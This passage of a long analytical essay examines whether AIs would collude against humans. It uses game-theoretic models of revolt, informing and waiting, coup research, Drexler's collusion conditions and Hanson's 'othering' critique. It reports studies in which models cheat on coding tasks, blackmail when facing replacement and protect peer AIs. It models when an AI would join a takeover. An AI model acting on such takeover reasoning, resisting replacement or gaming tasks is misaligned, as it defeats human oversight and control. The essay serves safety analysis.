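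Assadi thinks people don't trade with animals mainly because animals can't understand an offer. He borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, that ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, if we could explain the job and pay them. Humans can understand offers, so AIs could include them in at least simple forms of trade. But the hen analogy doesn't depend on whether hens can talk. If humans could sell only things that AIs could produce more cheaply, being able to discuss a price wouldn't help humans much.

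Filan objected that animals do seem to understand not wanting to be killed, yet people kill pigs. Assadi answered that pigs don't follow a rule against killing either. He also said most people have never considered that more capable beings might one day treat them the way people treat animals, whereas AIs will know better AIs are coming.

Filan then mentioned people who work on AI risk, many of whom have thought about this. He believed that they are more likely than the general population to be vegetarian, but that most are not. This is only an impression, but it suggests that expecting to become the weaker party hasn't changed how most of them treat weaker creatures. Perhaps they doubt that future AIs will follow their example, while Assadi's mechanism requires AIs to believe that their successors will follow theirs.

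### Whether a rule for AIs alone would last

Assadi considers three rules that could replace the present system. Property rights could belong to a single superintelligence, to all agents with a superhuman ability to coordinate, or to all AIs simply because they are AIs. The first rule would require one AI to dominate the rest. Assadi thinks that under the second, it would be unclear which agents qualified if AIs differed widely in their ability to coordinate. The alliance argument depends on the third rule.

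A rule that covers only AIs has the advantage of a clear boundary. Goldstein discusses the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that limits in war tend to hold at conspicuous lines, such as a coastline or the distinction between nuclear and other weapons. The difference between humans and AIs could be such a line. AIs might find it harder to agree on a rule that excluded outdated AIs, because the difference between a useful AI and an outdated one is a matter of degree.

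But a clear line may not be enough if the strongest AIs would gain by crossing it. As in the models of self-enforcing coalitions, the result depends on the balance of power. The fear of being next protects humans only if the group of protected owners would keep shrinking after humans lost their property. If the A and B AIs together could hold off the C AIs, the shrinking would stop there, and the A AIs could safely join in robbing humans.

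If new and stronger classes of AI keep arriving, the A and B AIs might eventually be too weak to defend themselves even together. They would then need the newer AIs to respect their savings voluntarily. Barnett suggested in 2024 that AIs might develop a norm of doing so. AIs might protect less capable agents because they expect to be overtaken themselves, just as people protect the elderly partly because they expect to grow old.

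Byrnes was not persuaded. He argued that almost all humans want to follow their culture's norms, which is why the few who don't rarely cause a norm to collapse. Among AIs without this motive, a norm would only be a rule that somebody enforced, and the enforcers might break it too. A broad coalition might also switch together to a new rule that suited all its members better.

One such rule would be never to rob a retired AI. It would give AIs the same protection as a rule against robbing anyone, while letting them take humans' property. AIs designing a system from scratch would probably choose it. Assadi's argument therefore depends on the fact that AIs would instead inherit a system that already includes humans, and would have to change it together.

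Changing property rights to exclude humans could be risky even for AIs that preferred the new rule. They would have to agree on how to treat companies partly owned by humans, or human minds running on computers. Some might also want to exclude idle AIs. An AI that couldn't predict who would keep their rights might prefer the existing rule. How much this protects humans depends on how well AIs can coordinate.

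Filan raised the possibility that property could break down even without a general agreement. If each of 200 AIs independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing something from humans, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63 per cent, and the others would then have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but suggested that AIs might police one another, as the United States should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land. However, each AI might leave this to the others.

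### Fast takeoff, Tasmania and partial losses

Assadi concedes that his argument fails in a fast takeoff, in which one AI surpasses the rest of the world so quickly that it doesn't need anyone else's work. Such an AI would have no practical reason to respect property. He has the same worry about a well-coordinated society of AIs that suddenly outgrows the rest of the economy. This second scenario is closer to the alliance argument.

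Assadi puts the chance that AI software will rapidly improve itself in this way at 5 to 10 per cent. He starts from a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that r has recently been above 1. He lowers his estimate for rapid self-improvement because past progress also relied on growing supplies of chips and data, whereas rapid self-improvement would happen too quickly for AIs to get many more chips, and they would have to produce all their own data. He describes measurements of r as extremely noisy, so his final figure is mostly a personal judgement.

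Assadi's other main concession is Tasmania, which he calls the most plausible case he knows of in which taking everything was clearly rational for the people who did it. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost much of its technology. When Europeans arrived around 1800, they found no central authority to negotiate with. They killed many of the Tasmanians and sent the survivors to a penal colony.

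Assadi thinks humans and AIs would differ from the Tasmanians and Europeans because they would begin with a smaller gap in ability and a shared system of property. Filan pointed out that the gap would presumably become just as large eventually. Assadi agreed, but expected AIs to have been part of the human system for a long time by then. His case for safety therefore depends on AIs joining the economy gradually, and on the system surviving after humans have lost the power to defend it.

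Assadi also argues that conquerors rarely take everything. According to one Mongol history, the Mongols planned to kill the people of northern China and turn the land into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead. But the Chinese were worth taxing because they worked, whereas humans whose labour was worthless could offer AIs only what they already owned. The royal family of Hyderabad is a somewhat better example, since it kept its lands throughout British rule and lost them only in 1948. However, local rulers could also be useful to an empire.

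AIs could also take a large part of what humans own and leave the rest. Assadi thinks Thomas Jefferson's policy of doing this to Native Americans was rational. The policy offered them help with modern farming while pressuring them to give up most of their land. AIs could do something similar through taxes or forced sales, which might worry other owners less than open theft.

Assadi estimates a 5 to 10 per cent risk of an outcome such as human extinction or slavery if AIs receive property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These figures don't include a takeover without theft, in which AIs make all the important decisions while humans live comfortably on 1 per cent of the world's property.

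## The problem of acting together and moving first

AIs that would gain by taking humans' property would still have to act before humans stopped them. Premise 6 is that they would, but a common interest isn't enough to make this true. Each AI might prefer to let the others take the risk, or it might be willing to take part but doubt that the others will.

### Leaving the risk to others

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest often fail to act on it, especially in large groups. Members who do nothing still benefit if the group succeeds, so each member has a reason to free-ride on the others' efforts.

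Suppose 20 AIs each value the end of human control at 10. Each AI that helps raises the chance of success by 3 percentage points but loses 1 by helping. If all 20 help, the chance of success is 60 per cent, which is worth 6 to each of them, or 5 after the loss. But one AI's help improves its own prospects by only 0.3, so it does better to stay out whatever the others do, and if they all reason this way, none of them helps.

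Olson's main remedy is a separate reward that only contributors receive, such as a share of the captured computers. If 19 AIs were already helping, a share worth 2 would bring in the last one. But if no others were helping, an AI would have only a 3 per cent chance of collecting its share, and the share would have to be worth more than 23. The reward therefore stops an AI from free-riding only if it already expects the others to join.

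An AI with much more at stake might act without any reward. If one of the 20 valued the end of human control at 40, its help would be worth 1.2 to it, more than the 1 it would lose by helping, so it would act even if it had to act alone.

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) reports experiments in which ten copies of a small language model played several games for 20 rounds each. In one game, each copy could gain by leaving the others to contribute to a common fund. The group did best when the copies couldn't see one another's individual choices, because seeing them spread free-riding. In another game, the group succeeded only if every copy cooperated, and the copies managed this however much they could see. Since all the players were copies of one model, the experiments can't show what AIs with different goals would do.

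### How sure an AI would have to be

The second game is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone.

Suppose an AI gains g if a move against humans succeeds and loses L if it fails, while staying out is worth s. If p is the chance of success, joining is better when

pg − (1 − p)L > s

which is the same as

p > (s + L) / (g + L).

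This is the earlier formula for joining an alliance, with failure written as a loss and the costs along the way left out.

| The AI's situation | g | L | s | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans will keep using it | 10 | 10 | 2 | 60% |
| Humans will reward it for informing on the others | 10 | 10 | 6 | 80% |
| Humans are about to replace it | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9% |
| Informing pays more than victory | 10 | 10 | 12 | No chance is high enough |

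The reward for informing influences an AI only to the extent that it believes humans will give it the reward. The AI about to be replaced needs very little confidence because it has almost nothing to lose.

The formula also gives staying out the same value whoever wins. An AI that could stay out and still benefit from a takeover would be harder to recruit. If the first AI in the table got 8 when the others won without it, and its help made no difference to the result, it would need an 86 per cent chance of success to join, instead of 60.

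The chance of success depends partly on how many others join. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) studied stag hunts that needed a minimum number of players to succeed in *Be Careful Who You Trust*. A player got 4 for joining a successful hunt, nothing for joining a failed one and 2 for staying out, so joining made sense if the hunt had at least an even chance of success. With five players who decide independently, this gives the following thresholds.

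| Players needed out of five | How likely each of the others must be to join |
|---|---|
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 39% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 5 | 84% |

An AI can therefore have serious doubts about each possible ally and still join, as long as the plan doesn't need all of them. In the experiments, groups of five that needed three players succeeded 97 per cent of the time even when the researchers reversed one player's choices. When they reversed four players' choices, the rate fell to 12 per cent. But Liu and colleagues had given the models the goal of helping the group coordinate, which misaligned AIs may not have.

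AIs coordinate less well when they work for different people. *Worse Together* (Lampinen, 2026) tested five leading models on tasks such as sharing a clinic's calendar. Teams in which each AI served a different user did worse than a single AI serving everyone, even when they could talk to one another. The teams also tended to stall as they grew. These office tasks had much less at stake than a takeover, so future AIs might try harder and do better.

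### What coups show about expectations

Military officers face a similar choice when a coup begins. For *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed participants in several in Ghana. He thinks a coup is a coordination game, rather than a contest like a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins. Good Authority quotes his definition of such a game, in which each person has an incentive to do what others are doing and so chooses according to beliefs about what they will do.

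*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the officers who spoke to Naunihal Singh said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose in a coup. They picked the likely winner, for their own sake and their soldiers'. In *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (Democracy Paradox, 2022), Singh says that officers also fear starting a civil war, and that some have backed a side they liked less because it seemed to be winning.

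In such a situation the stronger side can lose. In Singh's account of the 1991 Soviet coup, the plotters were much more powerful than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, so they called off an attack on the parliament, and the coup soon collapsed.

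If AIs are in a coordination game too, their combined strength matters less than premise 1 suggests. While humans are in charge, obedience is the focal point, because each AI has seen the others obey every day. An AI that wanted a revolt might keep obeying just because it expected the others to. But a revolt that seemed to be succeeding could quickly attract AIs that had not helped plan it.

Some current models do follow the example of other AIs. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave AIs coding tasks that they could complete only by cheating. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78 per cent of the time when a teammate stayed silent, 98 per cent after the teammate said it had cheated and 45 per cent after it said it had reported the problem honestly. Some of the AIs that cheated called cheating the team's norm. However, two Claude models never cheated,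 whatever the teammate said. The models that were influenced may have been imitating their teammate, without working out which side would win.

Critics think Singh underrates loyalty. Orbach points to the plot against Hitler in July 1944. The conspirators kept claiming the whole army was behind them, but once it was clear that Hitler had survived, officers didn't believe soldiers would turn against him. In Japan in 1936, a revolt by junior officers had no chance once the emperor ordered the army to suppress it. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Beth Rabinowitz discusses a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana. Singh thinks it nearly succeeded because the plotters controlled information, but it failed when loyal mid-level officers arrested them.

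If every AI knew that some of the others would side with humans whatever the odds, each would think a revolt less likely to succeed, so even the disloyal ones would be more likely to stay out.

Officers on both sides of a coup want to rule the country without ruining it, and the losers often surrender or flee. The comparison with AI fails on this important point, because an AI that expected humans to delete it after a failed revolt would have less reason to give up when the odds turned against it.

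### Moving early and waiting

The AI about to be replaced should join any move with more than a 9 per cent chance of success. It might also move alone, because it has little time to find allies and any AI it approached could inform on it. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang describes findings in which models facing replacement escalated to blackmail and espionage. These findings suggest that the threat of replacement can change what a model is willing to do, although blackmail and espionage are much less extreme than attempting a takeover.

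An AI whose power is growing has a reason to wait. Suppose a revolt led by the trading AI would have a 70 per cent chance of success now and 90 per cent next year. With g and L both at 10, moving now is worth 4 to it and moving next year is worth 8. If being stopped or replaced before then would leave it with nothing, it should wait as long as the risk of that is below 50 per cent. If its chance of success weren't growing, even a small risk of replacement would be a reason to move now.

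Two AIs that both want a takeover may disagree about when to attempt it. Suppose humans will replace the protein AI next month, and its chance of succeeding alone is 20 per cent. Trying is worth 1.2 to it and doing nothing is worth 0, so it tries. If it fails and humans become more careful, the trading AI's chance of success next year might fall from 90 to 50 per cent. That is below the 60 per cent it needs to make an attempt worthwhile, so it would stay obedient and end up with 2 instead of 8.

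The trading AI would want to prevent the attempt. It could promise to restore the protein AI after a later victory, but the protein AI couldn't enforce the promise. It could also join at once. If the two together had a 75 per cent chance of success, joining would be worth 5 to the trading AI, compared with the 2 it can expect after a failed attempt. A desperate AI could therefore draw a patient one into revolting too early. But if humans offered a reward worth 6 for a warning, the trading AI would do better to warn them. The warning wouldn't show that the trading AI was on their side, since it might only be protecting its own plans.

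An early failure would help humans by showing them that the danger was real, and it might also make other AIs less confident. Singh thinks past coups affect later ones in a similar way, because officers who have seen one succeed expect the next to succeed too. Rabinowitz doubts that a failed coup always makes officers less confident. If the leader of a new coup has the army's respect, officers can blame the earlier failure on incompetent plotters. A more capable AI might similarly decide that a weaker one's defeat was poor evidence about its own chances.

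The warning is also useful only if humans respond well. They might treat the failure as a fault in one model, replace it and carry on. Or they might decide to replace every AI they have. The other AIs would then be in the same position as the one that revolted, and a 9 per cent chance would be enough for them to revolt too.

### Drexler's conditions and Yudkowsky's reply

Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* lists conditions that help or hinder collusion. He republished the list with new comments in 2025, in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

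| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| Few AIs | Many AIs |
| A plan that survives some defectors | A plan that fails unless everyone joins |
| AIs with similar histories and goals | AIs with different histories and opposed goals |
| Free communication | Limited communication |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can barely observe |
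| Shared knowledge of all these facts | No shared knowledge of them |

Drexler argues that developers have ordinary reasons to create the conditions on the right. For example, someone who wants a good answer to a hard question might ask several different AIs to propose answers and several others to find mistakes. Any one critic could then spoil an attempt at deception. He concludes that a group of AIs can be trustworthy even if no single member is.

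In a 2022 online discussion of the list, one reader thought that copies of the same AI would have no reason to betray one another, and that language models trained on much of the world's text would have a lot of knowledge in common. Drexler answered that people should treat copies as a single source of information. He wanted to show that some arrangements prevent collusion, so examples of arrangements that don't prevent it did not count against his argument.

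AIs from different developers seem to differ in how they treat a partner. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games. The models were about equally good at coordinating when their interests matched, but their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. The rate could also change sharply between generations, falling from 50 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. An AI therefore couldn't safely judge a new model by its predecessor.

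Yudkowsky replied in the same discussion that if 20 AIs far smarter than humans would all do better by cooperating than by all betraying one another, it was arrogant to expect that humans could make them choose betrayal. The AIs might find a strategy that no human had considered, or each could model the range of AIs it might be dealing with and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return.

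Drexler said that dismissing a promising approach required something like a theorem. Yudkowsky didn't think anyone would produce a formal proof. He accepted that some possible group of 20 AIs would include a defector, and that humans might prevent cooperation among weaker AIs. But he asked how people could use those weaker AIs to protect the world from stronger ones six months later. Drexler would use them to design and build defences before the stronger AIs arrived.

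Cooperating when others seem likely enough to cooperate is a good rule for a stag hunt, but it can lead to either equilibrium, with all 20 AIs joining or all 20 staying out. Yudkowsky could answer that very intelligent AIs would see which result was better for them and expect one another to choose it. This is plausible if they are nearly certain to win, because joining is then worth about 10 and informing is worth 6, so no AI has a reason to betray the others.

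His reply is weaker if informing is worth more than winning. If informing were worth 12, an AI would inform even if it was sure that the revolt would otherwise succeed. The AIs would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, and being smart enough to predict one another wouldn't help them unless each also saw its choice as linked to the others'. Humans could most easily offer a reward that large to an AI that wants little.

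Drexler and Yudkowsky also have different systems in mind. Yudkowsky's 20 AIs have lasting goals that a takeover would serve. Drexler thinks people can get very advanced abilities from systems that answer questions or carry out limited tasks, and many of these would have nothing to gain from a revolt. But he accepts that somebody could still build dangerous AIs through malice or incompetence, so he thinks the world also needs strong defences.

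### Whether one defector is enough

Whether a plan can survive defectors is probably the most important of Drexler's conditions, because it changes the effect of several others.

| Number of AIs | Chance that each sticks to the plan | Chance of success if all must | Chance of success if three-quarters are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95% | 81% | 99% |
| 20 | 95% | 36% | Over 99.9% |
| 4 | 70% | 24% | 65% |
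| 20 | 70% | 0.1% | 42% |

If the plan needs every AI, each additional one makes it less likely to work. If three-quarters are enough, adding AIs helps the plot when its members are very reliable and hurts it when they aren't. This difference may settle a disagreement in the 2022 discussion. One commenter objected to Drexler's first condition by pointing out that dictators keep their inner circles small, because a larger circle makes it easier to gather enough people for a coup. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among humans. Both can be right, since a coup needs only some of the circle, while Drexler means a secret that everyone has to keep.

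Similarity between the AIs matters for the same reason. If the 20 AIs in the second row were copies that always made the same choice, a plan that needed all of them would have a 95 per cent chance instead of 36 per cent.

A defector can do more damage to a revolt by informing humans than by staying out. If an AI stays out, the revolt loses that AI's strength, but the others may be able to succeed without it. An AI that informs can end the plan before it begins, provided humans believe the warning and can still act on it. A plot is therefore most fragile while it is still secret. Once the fighting has started, humans already know about the revolt, and a partial coalition may be enough to win.

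It is hard to estimate how many AIs would inform on the others. In Ozer and colleagues' study of cheating teammates, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the teammate's confession in 87 to 97 per cent of their final reports, while the other five models did so in 0 to 20 per cent. One of the five, GPT-5.6 Sol, never opened the message containing the confession, so its failure to mention it means little. If those rates carried over to a plot, a secret shared with a few Claude models would almost certainly get out. But the study involved cheating on a small task, and the AIs gave up nothing by reporting it.

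The experiments in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* point the other way. Models sometimes misbehaved to protect another AI, even one they recognised as uncooperative. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers' suggestion that the cause might be a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". An AI with that aversion would gain less from informing. If the aversion reduced the value of informing from 6 to 3, the AI would need a 65 per cent chance of success to join a revolt, instead of 80 per cent.

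### Takeover without a first move

AIs could also gain control without any of them having to start an attack. Companies might let AIs choose their suppliers, then set their budgets, then decide whom to hire, because each change saves money. An AI that accepts a larger role when humans offer it one is only doing its job. It has little to lose if other AIs turn down similar offers, so it doesn't need to be confident about what they will do. In *AI 2027*, humans also approve nearly every step towards the takeover, though the AIs are following a plan.

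But a gradual takeover may need no alliance. People could hand over decisions to AIs that all do what they are asked, and later find that they can't take those decisions back. People would then have lost control without the AIs having agreed on anything. This would be a joint takeover only if the AIs deliberately contributed to it, for example if each advised its owners to hand over more decisions because it expected the other AIs to give the same advice.

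Small steps could make such an understanding easier to reach because they involve repeated decisions that other AIs can observe, one of the conditions that Drexler says make collusion easier. An AI could take a small risk, see how the others respond and then take a larger one. In Affonso's repeated games, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth of ten rounds and never in the tenth, when the other player could no longer retaliate. A gradual takeover has no announced last round, so similar AIs might cooperate for a long time and turn on one another only once humans no longer mattered.

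A slow takeover would give the AIs many chances to betray one another. If it took 50 steps, and each carried a 2 per cent chance that some AI would warn humans in time to stop it, the AIs would have about a 36 per cent chance of finishing. The risk to them would probably be highest in the early steps. Later, humans might depend on the AIs too heavily to act on a warning, and would have less to offer an AI for giving one.

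## Whether the main division would run between AIs and humans

The alliance argument predicts that a world of many competing companies, states and AI systems would end up divided mainly between AIs and humans. This prediction needs an explanation, even though the argument doesn't require AIs to feel any kinship. The protein AI and the trading AI have different developers, goals and jobs, and it isn't obvious why both being AIs should matter more to them than these differences. Unless AIs do form a side, an AI that warned humans about a plot wouldn't be betraying its own side.

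### The charge of "othering"

Robin Hanson thinks the prediction comes partly from prejudice. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a 2022 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that people mostly help and harm each other through relationships, such as those between employers and employees or between rival armies, and that competition limits the harm. Workers can leave a bad employer for a better one, and an army has to worry about the other armies that might oppose it. Hanson expects the same checks to apply when AIs take over these roles, because a clever AI would have clever AI competitors and humans would have AI advisers.

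One of Hanson's examples is an AI that schedules cars for a taxi company. If it stopped sending them where passengers wanted to go, the company would soon notice and replace it. An AI that commanded an army and ignored its government could do far more damage. But companies and armies already face the risk of coups by people, and he sees no reason to worry more about losing an army to an AI than to a group of humans.

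This reasoning fails if all the AIs are on the same side, because the AI commander's competitors would then be its allies. Hanson attributes to Yudkowsky the claim that advanced AIs would naturally merge into a single system to defeat such checks. He considers this implausible.

Hanson later recorded conversations about AI risk with more than a dozen people. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* (Overcoming Bias), he concludes that the best single explanation for their disagreements is how much each person "others" AIs, meaning how strongly they favour "us" humans over "them". People who strongly favour their own race or country tend to think badly of outsiders and see them as all alike. Hanson says that people who favour humans over AIs similarly tend to see AIs as less varied, more selfish and deceptive, and more willing and able to coordinate a violent revolution.

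Hanson's evidence is that these opinions tend to go together, which he would otherwise find puzzling. But ordinary reasoning could also connect them. Someone who expects AIs to have strange goals has a reason to expect them to hide those goals. Hanson accepts that seeing differences can cause othering as well as result from it. A belief could also be true even if prejudice explained why people hold it.

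His other reasons don't depend on anyone's psychology. He expects early AIs to share many human values and habits because companies will build them to do human jobs. He also expects better methods of coordination to help humans almost as much as AIs. Finally, he thinks law and competition do more than goodwill to keep the peace among people and powerful organisations. If he is right about coordination, premise 4 is doubtful, because humans could join the agreements that AIs make.

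Carlsmith's *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024) examines Hanson's charge that fearing future AIs much more than future humans is only partiality towards one's own group. As Carlsmith reconstructs the argument, people who worry about AI have two reasons for the extra fear. They think AIs are more likely than future humans to kill people, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and they think AIs' values would make the future almost worthless. Hanson concludes that the extra fear is only partiality because he thinks neither belief is true.

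Carlsmith answers that it is sometimes right to fear those who are different. If Bob is different because he likes to murder people, others have good reason to keep him away from power. Carlsmith adds that writers like Yudkowsky are generally happy to care about the welfare of AIs and don't mind that they are made of silicon. He thinks Hanson moves too quickly from claiming that developers will train AIs to fit into the human economy to claiming that AIs will have roughly human values, and too readily assumes that the law will keep protecting humans if AIs have most of the hard power.

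Carlsmith is more interested in another of Hanson's points, that human values have changed enormously. Hanson thinks reasoning had little to do with this change, so even without AI, people many generations from now might want things that would horrify us. Carlsmith does not see this as a reason to worry less about AIs. If Hanson is right, he thinks, anyone who cares about the future would also have a reason to try to control the values of future humans, and he is uncomfortable with that kind of control.

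This exchange is mostly about whether AIs would be dangerous. It leaves open whether they would work together, since each could be dangerous on its own.

### Clever people as a side that never formed

Matthew Barnett pointed out this gap in a comment on Carlsmith's essay. He thinks Hanson, in writing about othering, is also denying that AIs would form a natural, unified coalition. Barnett compares AIs to clever people, who could in principle unite and defeat everyone else. They don't, partly because they rarely see themselves as a group. Their interests are diverse, and joining such a coalition would do little to further them. Barnett expects future power struggles to divide the world along lines other than the one between humans and AIs.

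If so, it is a mistake to treat many AIs, or even many copies of one AI, as a single agent. Barnett criticises a takeover story by Ajeya Cotra for using the name "Alex" sometimes for one copy of a model and sometimes for the whole coalition of copies. He also argues that an AI trained to catch deception in other AIs has no strong reason to abandon its training and join them, because it won't necessarily think of itself as an AI fighting against humans.

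The comparison with clever people has some weaknesses. Cleverness is a matter of degree, so people trying to form a coalition of the clever would keep arguing about who belonged. The boundary between AIs and humans is much clearer. Clever people also have parents, children and friends who are less clever, and they live under laws that give everyone the same basic rights. Misaligned AIs would have no human relatives, and current law does not treat them as equal to people.

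A clear boundary between two groups isn't enough to make them opposing sides. Everyone knows their own age, and people under 50 could probably overpower everyone older and take their houses. They don't try, partly because they love some of those people and expect to grow old themselves. Many also have more pressing disagreements with people their own age. Misaligned AIs might lack affection for humans, but they could still have more pressing disagreements with one another than with humans.

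Another commenter replied that Barnett was assuming there would be many reliably aligned AIs. Without them, the commenter thought, AIs might not form a unified coalition, but the other outcomes could look much the same to humans. This is a fair caution against taking comfort in Barnett's argument, since several hostile factions could be as deadly as one. But it supports only the conclusion that humans would lose, not the alliance argument's explanation that they would lose because AIs united against them.

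### Chewas and Tumbukas

Political scientists face a similar puzzle about human groups. People in most countries differ in language, religion, region and class, but only some of these differences become political divisions. Daniel Posner studied one case in *The Political Salience of Cultural Difference* (2004).

The border between Zambia and Malawi runs through the homelands of two peoples, the Chewas and the Tumbukas, so both countries have communities of each. Posner treated this as a natural experiment, in which events outside a researcher's control create a useful comparison. He found that the cultural differences between Chewas and Tumbukas were the same on both sides of the border, but that the two peoples were political adversaries in Malawi and allies in Zambia.

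Posner attributes this to the size of each group relative to its country. In Malawi, Chewas and Tumbukas are both large groups, so a politician can build a coalition around either of them. In Zambia, both are too small for that.

Suppose that Chewas are 45 per cent of voters in one country and Tumbukas are 35 per cent. A politician who appeals only to Chewas needs just a few more votes to win. If they are 7 and 4 per cent of voters in another country, the same appeal would lose, and the politician would do better to tell both groups that they belong together. (These percentages are invented.)

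In UCLA's *What Drives Political Divides* (2018), Posner says that competition comes before the social divisions people use to win it. Once there is power to win, politicians can search old grievances for a story to justify where they draw the line between "us" and "them."

The study compares only two groups in two countries. The cultural difference between the groups is the same in both countries, but Zambia and Malawi could differ in other ways that affect politics. Still, the study is good evidence that a large difference between two groups needn't divide them politically. That supports Hanson and Barnett, because even a huge difference between human and artificial minds would not by itself make humans and AIs opposing sides.

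Posner's explanation also suggests when the difference might start to matter. In a hypothetical case with two countries, X and Y, each party has a percentage of the world's total power.

| Period | People of X | People of Y | Protein AI | Trading AI | Divisions that could help someone win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50 | 45 | 2 | 3 | X against Y |
| Middle | 24 | 22 | 24 | 30 | AIs against humans, or several mixed coalitions |
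| Late | 2 | 2 | 47 | 49 | One AI against the other |

In the early period, the two AIs have only 5 per cent between them, so an alliance of AIs would be too small to win, like a party of Chewas in Zambia. Each AI is more useful as a partner for one of the countries. In the late period, an alliance of the AIs would hold 96 per cent, far more than either needs, so the important contest is between them. Humans would be useful allies only if the AIs were almost evenly matched.

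An alliance of AIs against humans is most useful in the middle period, when the two AIs together have 54 per cent, but so do the trading AI and the people of X. Group size therefore explains why AIs might ally against humans at this stage, but not why they would choose that alliance over a mixed one.

The comparison with voters has limits. The winners of an election in Malawi don't normally erase the losers' goals, but humans might erase a misaligned AI's goals. Such an AI has a reason to oppose humans even when "AI" isn't a convenient category for winning power. Elections also recur, so the losers can hope to build a better coalition next time, whereas a takeover might happen only once.

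### Other lines along which sides could form

Several other divisions could compete with the one between AIs and humans.

| Division | What the members of a side would share | Humans' position |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Similar training and perhaps similar values | A company's owners and staff may be on the same side as its AIs |
| State | The protection of one government and its armed forces | Citizens and AIs of one country oppose those of another |
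| Owner | Dependence on the same person or organisation | Owners lead the sides for as long as their AIs obey |
| Model generation | For older models, the risk of replacement by newer ones | Humans and older models may both fear the newest models |
| Degree of alignment | At least some concern for people | Humans have allies among the AIs |

A division by developer is plausible if similar training produces similar values. An AI might then prefer its own successor to a rival company's model, and an alliance of one company's AIs would need less bargaining. But companies train their models on much of the same text and copy one another's methods, so the AIs of different companies could be fairly similar too.

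States have more to offer an AI than companies do. A government can protect a data centre with soldiers and threaten an AI's enemies in ways that a company can't. An AI that relied on American forces for its safety would have a reason to want America to win a conflict with China. In the AI Futures Project's scenarios, misaligned AIs in the two countries instead make a deal with each other without their governments' knowledge. But those AIs already expect their own developers to be a danger to them. An AI that felt safe with its government might turn down the same deal.

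Hanson relied on ownership when he objected, in a debate about his 2022 post, to a comparison between humans and horses. He said that horses didn't build humans, and that humans didn't each start out serving a particular horse. An AI that starts as one company's employee will probably know more about that company's interests than about the interests of AIs elsewhere, and it might also gain when the company does. This wouldn't restrain an AI that had only been pretending to serve.

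Older AIs could side with humans. Assadi argues that newer AIs make older AIs obsolete as well as humans, so both groups want property to be safe. But older AIs might instead try to escape obsolescence by joining the newest AIs, especially if the newest AIs could offer them upgrades.

The last division in the table would be best for humans, but it exists only if some powerful AIs care about people at least a little. It would also be harder to see than the others. People usually know who developed an AI, but even the developer may not know how aligned it is. Misaligned AIs could claim to be on the humans' side until it was safe to leave.

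One AI can be on several of these sides at once. Suppose the trading AI is an older American model, the protein AI is an older Chinese model, and an American company has just released a third AI that could replace both. The trading AI's natural partner is the new model in a dispute between America and China, but the protein AI in a dispute about replacing old models. Divisions that cut across one another make permanent sides less likely, because an opponent in one dispute may be an ally in the next.

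They work less well when one dispute matters much more than the rest. If humans were about to shut down all three AIs, their quarrels over nationality and age would matter little. Whether AIs would ally against humans therefore depends partly on how urgent their dispute with humans is compared with their disputes with one another.

### Mixed factions and later rounds

Daniel Kokotajlo answered Hanson in the same debate. He sketched how his early scenario *What 2026 looks like* (2021), which ends before any catastrophe, might continue. Chatbots would learn to plan, persuade and write software better than people, and slowly gain influence. Well before 2030 or so, some coalition of AIs would firmly control the world's long-term future.

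Kokotajlo doesn't assume that this coalition would include every AI from the beginning. All but one of the AIs might first join with humans to defeat the remaining one. The winners would then have to decide whether to exclude another AI or the humans next. Since AIs would be gaining power quickly, he expects that humans would eventually be more of a liability than an asset to whichever side they were on.

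He gives two reasons why this point might come early. AI factions might find that lying is the most effective way to win human support, so their human followers would have no real claim on the spoils. And in a war between AIs, a faction that didn't have to avoid harming people would have more options than one that did.

A simple calculation shows how the second reason would work. Suppose the AIs in a faction have a power of 8 and its human members have a power of 2. Protecting the humans rules out some useful strategies, which reduces the faction's total power by 5 per cent, or 0.5. The humans are worth keeping because they add 2. If the AIs' power then grows tenfold while the humans' stays the same, the total is 82 and the 5 per cent loss is 4.1, which is more than the humans add. But if the loss stayed at 0.5, for example because the humans only needed a safe place to live, the faction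 would still be slightly better off with them.

A faction can also drop its human members without making peace with its enemies. If the protein AI and the trading AI each led a mixed faction, each could abandon its own humans while at war with the other. Humans would lose everything even though the AIs had never allied. In other cases, the foresight of other members would protect humans. In the formal model of juntas, a player who sees that it would be removed next may refuse to help remove someone weaker.

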